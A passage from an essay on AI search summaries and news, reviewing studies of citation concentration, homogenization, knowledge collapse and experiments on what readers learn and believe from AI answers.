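Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Ten outlets with 10% each give 10 × 10², or 1,000. If one outlet has 30%, another has 20% and five have 10% each, the index is 900 + 400 + 500, or 1,800. A single outlet with the whole market gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized outlets, so the seven-outlet market is as concentrated as one with about 5.6 equal outlets.

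*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) calculates this index twice for each country, once from visits to news websites and once from how often AI systems cite those websites. The citation counts come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search data to marketers. It records the sources that five AI systems cite when they answer questions from Google's "People also ask" list. For the median country, the table gives the citation index divided by the visit index, so a figure above 1 means that AI citations are more concentrated than visits.

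| System | By outlet | By owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated, by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

At Gemini's ratio, if a country's news visits were as concentrated as they would be among ten equal outlets, its citations would be as concentrated as they would be among fewer than five. Carragher and Carley acknowledge that some of this may be unavoidable because an AI answer has room for only a few sources. The Ahrefs questions were also mostly in English, which favors English-language outlets. But when the researchers looked only at outlets that publish in English or in countries where much of the press does, the concentration by outlet was only somewhat weaker and the concentration by owner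 was unchanged.

They also compared AI Overviews with Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. They estimated that the merger raised the concentration of American news ownership by 9.9%, and that sending all search traffic through AI Overviews would raise it by 33.3% if visits were distributed in the same way as citations. That assumption is doubtful because readers click few of the links in Overviews. The 33.3% figure is therefore better evidence of whose reporting the answers use than of where readers will go.

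The language of a question also affects which outlets the answer cites. In a second dataset, Carragher and Carley studied questions that people in 16 countries had asked in their national language. State-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their share of visits would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received 61% as many as predicted. State media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own outlets when questions were in the national language and 6.0% when they were in English. Most of this difference came from Russia and China. A Russian who asks in Russian may therefore get a different account from one who asks in English, even though the answers in each language rely on a narrow set of outlets.

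That second dataset comes from AI Search Arena, a website where people compare two AI answers to the same question. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) had already analyzed it. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave more than 366,000 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. OpenAI's shares imply an index of about 800, equivalent to roughly 12 equally cited outlets for users worldwide. Google's imply an index below 125, equivalent to at least 80 such outlets.

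Yang found that OpenAI's models were the most concentrated, but Gemini was the most concentrated in the Ahrefs data. The studies used different questions and model versions, and Yang combined all countries while Carragher and Carley analyzed each country separately. A ranking of companies on this measure is therefore unreliable, although both studies found that the models relied heavily on a few outlets.

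Users do not seem to choose between AI answers based on the quality or political leaning of their news sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither had a detectable effect on which answer people preferred, though they tended to prefer the longer one.

Counting outlets also exaggerates how varied the news was before AI. The Iowa dailies, for example, relied on a single Associated Press wire. A chatbot that cites Reuters may give its user the same report that a local paper would have printed. For national and foreign news, then, some of the measured concentration reflects a reliance on wire services that existed before AI but was harder to see. This argument is weaker for a local dispute such as the one over the invented rent cap, because no wire report would replace the newspaper's own account of who paid for the study.

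### Whether different systems agree

Premise 5 would also be weaker if ChatGPT and Google told their users different things. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and compared the 100 websites each cited most. The list for GPT-4o mini with web search overlapped only 24% with the list for Google's AI Overviews and 25% with the list for ordinary Google results, while the two Google lists overlapped 68%. The GPT model took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and almost none from social media. Overviews took about 10% from reference works and 8.5% from social media. The researchers worry that people who ask the same question on different systems get different answers without knowing it, which is almost the opposite of homogenization.

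The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on same-day news also differed in how often they used the BBC. Yang found that models from the same company had more similar patterns of news citations than models from different companies. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the scores were 0.82 to 0.99 within a company and 0.11 to 0.58 between companies.

However, the systems agree more about which of a single country's news outlets to cite most than their differences elsewhere suggest. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by visits and by citations from each system. A system's ranking typically had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking by visits. If popularity were all that two systems' rankings had in common, they would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. They actually correlated at 0.65, so popularity does not fully explain their agreement.

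Systems with different sources can also have the same tendencies, so using several systems doesn't cancel them out. All three browsers in Xia and colleagues' audit toned down anger. In the data that Yang used, outlets whose links are shared mostly by Republicans made up at most 1.2% of any company's news citations, compared with 14.5% to 26.3% for outlets whose links are shared mostly by Democrats.

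### Whether answers make the same claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims directly. They asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 for information on 155 topics, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, using 200 different requests for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims. Software then grouped two claims together if each implied the other, so that a reworded claim would not count as a new one.

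To score the result, the researchers borrowed a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one claim 70% of the time and three others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because most answers repeat the same claim.

In three of the four model families, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an average score of 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than GPT-5. Retrieval increased variety, which is encouraging for AI search, but it helped more on topics about the United States than on those about most other countries. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries where the researchers could compare Wikipedia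 editions, the models' claims matched the English edition more than the local one.

The search score overstates the variety in what people read, because it gives every page the same weight and few people open the page ranked 40th. It describes the variety a town would see if its residents spread their clicks widely. Within single results pages, *The Rise of AI Search* also found less variety in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after software had paraphrased both to remove differences of style. Wright and colleagues note that variety is different from accuracy, and a false claim raises D as much as a true one.

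A diversity score doesn't show which claims disappear. To identify them, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (*Narrowing the Horizon*, September 2026) studied eight families of open models. They compared each family's base model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions its developer had trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They asked each model 64 versions of a question about the best solution to the climate crisis, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

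The large trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did, with odds about 45 times as high. If a base model mentioned it in 10% of answers, a trained model with odds 45 times as high would mention it in about 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power all became rarer. Answers shifted in a similar way when the researchers asked about poverty and homelessness. Retraining workers and a universal basic income became more common answers, while the odds of mentioning reforms aimed at landlords fell by a factor of about 22.

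These prompts asked for one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution, which leaves little room for variety. None of the models could search the web, and retrieved articles could restore some of the missing topics. The changes also didn't always go in the same direction, since four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open ones did. Peter and colleagues warn against treating diversity as a goal in itself, because further training also removes toxic and irrelevant answers. Still, the study shows how thousands of people who ask for "the best solution" could all read about technology and rarely about politics, without any of them reading a false statement.

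People can recover some of the missing variety by asking for it. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models to write about well-known members of a profession. Ten separate replies contained only about two to four different valid names on average. Asking the same model for several answers, or then requesting someone else, produced more names. Different models also favored different names. A resident may therefore learn about the builders' cooperative by asking "What other positions are there on the rent cap?", but they first have to realize that someone may be missing.

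### What readers have in common

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the most direct test of premise 5, an experiment run by the *Washington Post*. The newspaper randomly divided 37,561 readers into two groups when they first searched its site between October 1 and November 7, 2024. One group got ordinary search results. The other got the same kind of results with an AI answer above them that cited up to five articles.

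The researchers sorted the articles into topics and counted the answers displayed and the articles opened. Readers who got AI answers received 69% more information on the most widely read topics. The share who encountered any of those topics rose from 37% to 55%, and any two readers had more in common. Yet attention also spread out, with the ten most popular topics making up 36.7% of everything the AI group read, compared with 41.1% for the other group. The average person's reading was equivalent to an even spread over 5.55 topics in the AI group and 4.58 in the other.

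Shared information and variety can therefore grow together. Both can increase because each reader received 82% more information, by searching more often and getting more from each search. In the example of the 20 facts, the summary would give everyone the same six, and each reader would then look up a few others.

The result depends on treating a displayed answer as one that somebody read. When only the articles people opened are counted, widely read topics reached 36.9% of the ordinary group and 35.1% of the AI group, so the AI group had no more common ground than the ordinary group. The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, not from its text, so an answer that left out the small builders and one that included them would both count as housing news. The experiment is good evidence that AI search need not narrow the range of subjects people encounter, at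 least within one newspaper's archive, but it can't show whether readers get the same account of a subject.

### Knowledge collapse

Some researchers fear that homogenization could reinforce itself. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

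Peterson's mathematical model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn nothing, pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, or pay less for an AI sample from the middle only. Public knowledge is the curve formed by the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample moves the public curve closer to the true curve, and they gradually learn which kind of sample earns them more. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public curve to be all there is to know.

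After nine generations, the gap between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. It was 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The paper reports that the 20% discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did.

By default, the model's AI samples exclude everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, a severe cutoff that would remove about 45% of all knowledge on an ordinary bell curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which would exclude about 5%, the effect was minimal. People who quickly noticed the value of rare knowledge also offset much of the discount. Without generational change, the tails became thinner but the problem did not keep getting worse. The model is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, which is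 how much summaries omit and whether readers notice, but it does not predict that collapse will happen.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a different route, in which good AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning and so produce less general knowledge for one another. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply in response to AI and the AI's precision passes a certain threshold, although popular accounts have presented the collapse as inevitable.

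Search can also create a loop. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from web pages, turned the answers into articles, and put those articles among the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers when asked ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were. After five rounds, each replacing one original page, all ten answers named the same people.

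Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and most of their questions were requests for recommendations, not news. They also added no new human writing between rounds, whereas reporters keep publishing. The danger is greater for a local dispute that the newspaper covered once before dozens of automated websites rewrote its story.

A mix of models may slow this kind of decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 small models. For ten rounds, the models in each group trained on a shuffled mixture of the whole group's output. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. Hodel and West suggest that a model can still learn from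 another model's text even when the model that produced it would learn nothing from it. Adding 10% human writing in each round reduced but did not remove the larger groups' advantage.

The experiment measured how well models predicted human-written text, not what anyone learned from them, and the models were tiny by current standards. The result supports having several independent systems, but it doesn't show that today's systems, which seem to share preferences among news sources, are different enough to provide the benefit.

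### Telling common ground from narrowing

A shared account has value. Lee and colleagues cite the argument that public deliberation depends on many people encountering the same topics. If the landlords have read only that permits fell and the tenants only that construction did not change, a public meeting may never get to discussing what the city should do. Fears of sameness are not new. Peterson notes that in the postwar years people worried that a handful of television channels would homogenize the public, and that critics of social media later worried about the reverse.

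The case for variety is that the shared account may be wrong or incomplete. Kirsten and colleagues cite research on scientific communities which found that groups that agree too early can settle on an inferior theory, while those that consider several positions for a time do better in the end. They accept that people often need a standard answer. They see more danger when people want to compare alternatives, or when a system repeats the same few examples to a whole population.

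The two arguments are compatible if people share a core of facts and some people still know the rest. In the example of the 20 facts, common ground would be useful if any two residents knew more of the same facts while enough people, say one resident in 20, still knew each fact. Narrowing would be harmful if the number of facts known that widely fell toward six, especially if the missing facts would change a reasonable person's view of the dispute.

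No published experiment seems to have measured both. Such an experiment would need to randomly assign whole communities to AI summaries or ordinary search, because neighbors talk and homogenization is a property of the group. Researchers would then test residents on the full list of facts and ask them to describe the positions they disagree with. They would have to count the distinct reports people had seen rather than the outlets, since different outlets often run the same wire copy. They would also need to repeat the test over several years, because a single round could not distinguish a stable loss of detail from the progressive narrowing in Peterson's model.

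## What readers learn and come to believe

Premise 4 of the gatekeeping argument is that the differences between AI summaries and reporting change what readers know or believe. A missing qualification does no harm to someone who would have skimmed past it in the article. A short text may even leave people better informed, because they finish it and remember it. Researchers have to test readers, because comparing texts can't show how the differences affect what people learn or believe.

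Studies of what people learn from AI appear to conflict. People who learned from AI had shallower knowledge in one set of experiments, better recall in another, and about the same knowledge in two more. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things.

### What a reader can take away

Knowing about a dispute can mean several things. In the invented rent-cap case, these questions would test them:

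| What the reader takes away | A question that would test it |
|---|---|
| Recall of facts | How much did building permits fall? |
| Depth of understanding | Why might two sound studies of the same cap disagree? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answers? |
| Opinion | Should the city keep the cap? |
| Knowing what the dispute is about | What does each group want, and what are its reasons? |

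A test of one kind of knowledge is weak evidence about other kinds. A resident who reads only the 38-word summary can give the 12% figure but can't describe the small builders' position. Another who reads the whole report might forget the figure within a week but still be able to explain why tenants would accept fewer new buildings in return for stable rents.

### Recall of facts

AI-written texts do best when readers are tested on recall. In the first experiment of *Generating the Past* (2025), Daniel Karell and colleagues had 193 people in the United States read about the Seattle General Strike, in which about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days in February 1919. Participants read either a text adapted from a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or an overview of about 500 words by GPT-4o, then answered factual questions. Those who read the AI text scored 0.48 standard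 deviations higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, the typical reader of the AI text did better than about 68% of those who read the experts' text.

This design favored the AI. The researchers had ChatGPT write five questions from the experts' text, then gave the questions and answers to the model that wrote the overview and told it to cover them. The experts wrote their post without knowing about the test.

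The second experiment, with 1,912 people, was a fairer comparison. It added a set of student protests from 1968 as a topic, replaced the blog post with Wikipedia articles edited to a similar length, and used only questions that could be answered from every version of the text. Readers of the AI texts again had an advantage in recall of 0.48 standard deviations. Knowing that a machine had written the text made no significant difference, and even GPT-4o texts with a deliberate left or right slant produced better recall than Wikipedia.

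The AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain the result. But every text contained the answers, so no question tested readers on anything the AI had left out. The experiments show that people can remember more from an AI text than from a human one of similar length, but they don't show whether a short summary teaches as much as a long report.

A summary's shortness could help or hurt what readers learn. Suppose a test has ten questions about the rent-cap report, and the summary covers five of them. Someone who reads the report and remembers 40% of it answers four questions correctly. To do as well, someone who reads the summary would have to remember four of its five points, or 80%, which is plausible for a text of 38 words. But even with equal scores, the two readers would know different things. For example, the second reader could not have learned from the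 summary that landlords paid for the study.

A summary can also help people who read or watch the source itself. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a research review, describes an experiment in which people learning from a video did better on an immediate test if they also received an AI-generated summary or diagram. This setup is more like AI bullet points above a newspaper article than an AI answer that replaces the article.

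### Depth of understanding

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania tested how people use what they have learned. Their *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people researched a practical topic for as long as they liked, using either an AI system or ordinary Google links, and then wrote advice to a friend.

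*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning than those who searched the web, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter, more generic and contained less factual information (Melumad, *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*). Other people, who did not know how the writers had researched it, found it less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

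In case ChatGPT had simply supplied fewer facts, the researchers had 1,979 people type a single query and showed all of them the same facts, either as a list of linked websites or as a summary. In another experiment, they compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview for advice on a healthier lifestyle, to rule out a difference between the two companies' products. In both experiments, the people who read summaries still learned less deeply by these measures.

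Adding links did not improve the result either. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes an experiment in which about 800 people took part, with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links.

Melumad argues that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine information themselves. The experiments fit this explanation, but people with summaries also spent less time on the topic, which could account for part of the difference. The advice participants wrote depends on effort as well as knowledge, and someone who writes two sentences about tomatoes may know enough to write six. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, although the results held up in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally.

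The effect might be different for a contested issue than for vegetable gardens or healthy habits. A resident who reads the landlords' press release, the newspaper and the tenants' website has to work out where they disagree, and may therefore understand the rent cap better than someone who reads only the press release.

Advice from people who used AI summaries was also less varied than advice from people who used web links, which is a form of homogenization in what readers take away. The facts alone can't account for this, because it appeared in the experiment where everyone had received the same facts.

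### Beliefs about political facts

Two research teams tested political topics and found that people learned about as much from AI as from web search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger test, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers asked 1,147 British residents to each research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest searched the internet.

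Before and after their research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with differing politics. The two topics that each person had not researched served as a comparison. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, by about the same amount whether people used chatbots or search. The changes were small, averaging less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. People with chatbots finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those who searched.

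Chatbots and search may not be exactly equal. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research had an average effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction was too small to matter. The interval extends past that range on both sides, so chatbots could have been better by up to half the average effect, or worse by up to about a third of it.

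Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now display AI summaries, so the search group may have read them too, which would make the two groups more alike. The chatbots in the trial generally could not search the web, so current ones might do better.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in two nationally representative American samples to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help. One sample learned about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. In both, people with ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, and about as much as those with Google.

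Set side by side, the experiments asked people to do quite different things:

| Experiments | What AI was compared with | What people had to do | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating the Past* | One human-written text of similar length | Answer factual questions | Better |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Free internet search | Rate true and false statements | About the same |
| Taylor and Richey | Google, or no help | Show what they had learned about crime or vaccines | About the same as Google |
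| Melumad and Yun | Google links | Write advice in their own words | Worse |

Recognizing a true statement is easier than producing one. A person may correctly agree that crime has fallen and still have little to write about why. Readers of an AI summary could therefore do as well as people who used search when judging a list of statements, but worse when answering an open question, and both results could be right. The Seattle experiments tested recall of a clearly written page, which is different again because participants didn't have to find or compare sources.

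The British trial also showed participants what to look for, because they rated the same statements before and after doing their research. Some probably asked the chatbot about the statements they had just read. In the rent-cap case, a statement-like prompt such as "Do small builders want an exemption?" would alert residents to a group that the summary leaves out, and a chatbot could then answer correctly. People who only read a summary don't get these prompts. The trial is good evidence that chatbots can answer political questions about as well as a search can, but weaker evidence about what people miss when they don't know what to ask.

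Averages can also hide differences between groups. Karell and colleagues found that AI texts improved recall for men and women and at all income and education levels. By contrast, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge* reports that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. That study included a survey experiment with 922 people in two countries. A ready-made text and a conversation may have different effects, since a conversation depends on what the user asks.

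### Confidence

A summary could do more harm by making people overconfident than by teaching them too little. In *A Little Bit of Knowledge* (2019), Nicolas Anspach, Jay Jennings and Kevin Arceneaux found that people learned something from the short article previews in Facebook's News Feed. But those who read only the previews thought they knew more than they did, especially if they tended to seek out strong emotions.

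To measure overconfidence, researchers have to compare what people know with what they think they know. Suppose a resident who has read nothing about the rent cap expects to get three of ten questions right, and does. After reading a preview, the resident expects six but gets four. Knowledge has risen by one question and confidence by three, so the resident is better informed but also more overconfident.

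So far, AI does not seem to have a distinctive effect of this kind. Taylor and Richey found that ChatGPT users were confident in what they had learned, but not substantially more or less so than Google users. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used AI summaries reported learning less than those who used links, which is nearly the opposite of the Facebook result.

These findings don't rule out overconfidence about a dispute. A three-sentence AI answer looks complete, whereas a Facebook preview is visibly just a headline and a line or two of text above a link. Someone who reads that landlords oppose the rent cap and tenants support it may wrongly feel quite sure they know who is involved, and testing them on the facts in the summary would not reveal the mistake.

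How people use a chatbot may also matter. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined changes in knowledge and confidence separately during conversations about politics. It concludes that users' engagement and political efficacy (roughly, their belief that they can understand and influence politics) mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. If so, a person who glances at an Overview may gain less than one who questions a chatbot, even if both read the same sentences.

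Researchers can't simply ask people whether a summary has influenced them, because people are poor judges of this. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% thought them accurate, and they were about evenly divided on whether the chatbot had influenced their perspective. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) randomly varied what 278 people saw of product reviews and Amazon's AI summaries of them. Participants said they preferred the reviews, yet they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected their judgment. The products presumably mattered less to them than their politics, so the underestimate might be smaller or larger for a public dispute.

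### How a one-sided summary changes opinions

Before AI Overviews, Google often answered a question with a featured snippet, an extract from one page shown in a box above the other results. In 2022, Markus Bink and colleagues found that people trusted these snippets enough to abandon a belief about a question that science can answer, even when the snippet was wrong. Featured snippets contain no AI-written text, so their influence must come partly from their position and their apparent authority as the answer.

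*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* tested whether AI summaries work the same way. In April 2025 Yiwei Xu, of the University of Maryland, and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed the same 12 results for its topic in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some participants saw only this list. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page, that mentioned only benefits or only harms.

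After looking at the page, people used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the topic, what they intended to do, and their support for a related policy.

| Outcome | Shift toward a summary of benefits, in points | Shift toward a summary of harms, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

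Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the group that saw no summary to about its 60th percentile. Readers of opposite summaries ended up about three-quarters of a point apart.

Xu's paper reports that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but for intentions and policies, only summaries of harms had clear effects. This contrast is only suggestive, because the difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself statistically significant. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

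A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, though position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. The findings about familiarity and trust are less secure because participants rated both after seeing the page, and the summary may have affected their answers.

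Everything in the summaries was already in the 12 results. The summaries changed people's attitudes only by selecting some of the claims and making them prominent, which is close to Entman's definition of framing. They did so even though the evidence for the other side was on the same page.

This experiment is not enough to support Premise 4, because the researchers told GPT-4o to be one-sided. They did not test a balanced summary or one that Google had displayed. Browser summaries often reduce the slant of an article, although the *DeepTRACE* audit found that AI search tools frequently give one-sided answers to debate questions. The experiment shows what a one-sided summary can do, but it does not measure how often real summaries have that effect.

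Repetition could also explain some of the shift. Participants who saw a summary of benefits read those claims there and could read them again in the results, but they saw each harm only once. A second list of results favoring the same claims might have had as large an effect as an AI summary. Showing some people a balanced summary and others a one-sided list of links would help separate these explanations.

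The setup was also artificial in other ways. Participants could not click on the results, the website names were invented, and they had not chosen to search for the topic. They answered the questions straight away, and half finished the study in under five minutes. Real searchers would sometimes open a page and might recognize a source they distrust.

### Opinions after an ordinary summary

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closer to testing premise 4. They compared Wikipedia with summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side. The 1,912 participants and the texts appear to be the same as in the second recall experiment. After reading about the Seattle strike and the student protests, participants gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate and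 whether school curricula should promote social justice.

The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no side requested | 3.57 | 0.14 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 | 0.28 more liberal |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 | 0.13 more conservative |

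All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so the shifts in opinion came from emphasis and wording. The same summary could apparently improve a reader's memory of the facts and also nudge their opinion. On a test of knowledge alone, the summaries would have looked like a clear improvement.

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small, and there is some reason to doubt it. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summary had no significant effect in any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that the summary had no effect. The deliberately liberal summaries affected all three groups, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

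In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but suggests that they could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. They could also fade within days, or stop growing once a person has seen the same emphasis a few times. An experiment that questions people immediately after a single reading session can't show which of these happens.

Wikipedia also differs from a news report, and the strike ended more than a century ago. People may hold firmer opinions about a rent cap that affects their own homes. But they may also know less about the details than they think, which would let a summary influence them more.

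Luettgau and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. In separate trials with 1,711 people, they instructed GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support what they already believed. On average, neither version changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary chatbot did. But the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, and the agreeable one supported whatever view the user started with. If half the users moved one way and half the other, many could have changed their minds without changing the average, so the trials are reassuring only about average accuracy.

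The main trial also measured opinions. People who researched a topic became somewhat more progressive on it, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. A study that compared readers of a summary with people who read nothing would therefore exaggerate the summary's effect.

### Summaries of what other people think

Social media companies also use AI to summarize discussions. These summaries describe people's opinions, so they can influence readers by shaping their impression of what others believe.

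Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two summary designs with 144 people, using simulated discussion threads on political topics. One displayed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it moved people further toward the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The other described the discussion in prose. In polarized threads, it gave people a mistaken impression of balance, and they changed their opinions less.

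Neither effect is necessarily harmful, since readers benefit from following the majority when it is right and from changing their minds less when the comments are misleading. But the experiment is direct evidence that the format of a summary affects readers' opinions. It also measured the effect on readers, whereas most research on false balance examines texts without checking whether readers come away with the wrong impression. The sample was small, and comment threads differ from news reports.

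In two larger-scale simulations of social media, people who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic increase in hostility. But they also took less part in the conversation, and their comments resembled the summary more closely (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*).

For the rent cap, this could mean a calmer argument on a neighborhood forum, where everyone debates the 12% fall and few people mention small builders. People whose arguments resembled the summary had not necessarily adopted its views, since they could have repeated its terms to disagree with it. Still, the result suggests that a summary can influence which arguments people think are worth making.

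### Testing a real summary of a live dispute

None of these experiments compares a full news article with the summary that an AI product actually gives of it, then checks whether readers understand the dispute. An experiment that did so would begin with a random sample of articles on current disputes, because a single article might happen to have an unusually good or bad summary. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four texts:

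| Text | What a comparison with the AI summary would show |
|---|---|
| The full article | Whether readers lose anything by getting the summary instead |
| A human-written summary of the same length | Whether AI is responsible for the loss, or just brevity |
| The headline alone | Whether the summary is better than what many people would otherwise read |
| The AI summary | – |

People in the article group should be free to stop reading whenever they like, as they would be at home. The software could record how far each person got, so that researchers can separate the value of the article from people's willingness to read it.

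Two weeks later, participants would explain in their own words what each group in the dispute wants and why. Members of each group would then judge whether the explanation of their position was fair, without knowing which text the writer had read. A landlord who could state the tenants' case in a way tenants considered fair would score well, whatever the landlord thought of the cap. Asking participants to explain the positions themselves also avoids the problem in the British trial, where participants might have learned what to look for from a list of statements.

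The researchers would ask separate questions about facts that appear in both texts and facts that appear only in the article, and people would say how confident they were in each answer. The researchers could then see whether readers of the summary recognized when they didn't know something, such as who had paid for a study, or guessed. They would also ask about opinions and check whether any shift matched a specific difference between the summary and the article. If summaries that dropped the word "may" left readers more certain that the cap had reduced building, and summaries that kept it did not, that would be the kind of evidence premise 4 requires.

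Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, the number Xu's team planned for. The difference of 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found requires about 800, or nearly 1,100 at the start if a quarter fail to return after two weeks. If the effect had halved by then, more than 3,200 people in each group would have to return.

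In a study of a live dispute, participants would keep hearing about it from neighbors, radio and other articles, which would probably shrink the differences between the groups. Researchers should not try to prevent this, because a gap that other coverage closes within two weeks matters less to public understanding than one that remains.

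## Who is answerable for a summary, and what could correct it

Any short text about a dispute will sometimes mislead people, whoever writes it, so it matters what happens after a mistake. Accountability for a summary requires that people can identify who is responsible for it, that someone outside the company can find its errors, and that someone can correct them.

### A newspaper's mistake and an AI answer's mistake

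If a newspaper falsely reported that the tenants' union opposes any exemption from the rent cap for small buildings, the union could call the editor and point to the sentence. Everyone who bought the paper would have the same text, and libraries would keep copies. The newspaper could then print a correction. Someone whose reputation suffered from a false report could also sue for libel.

If the sentence appears in an AI Overview, the union may never find out. Answers vary from run to run, and AI Mode can draw on a user's Gmail, so the union's staff could type the same question and get a correct answer. Google may keep a record of what it displayed, but the public has none. Even if Google fixes the problem, the people who read the false sentence will probably never hear about it.

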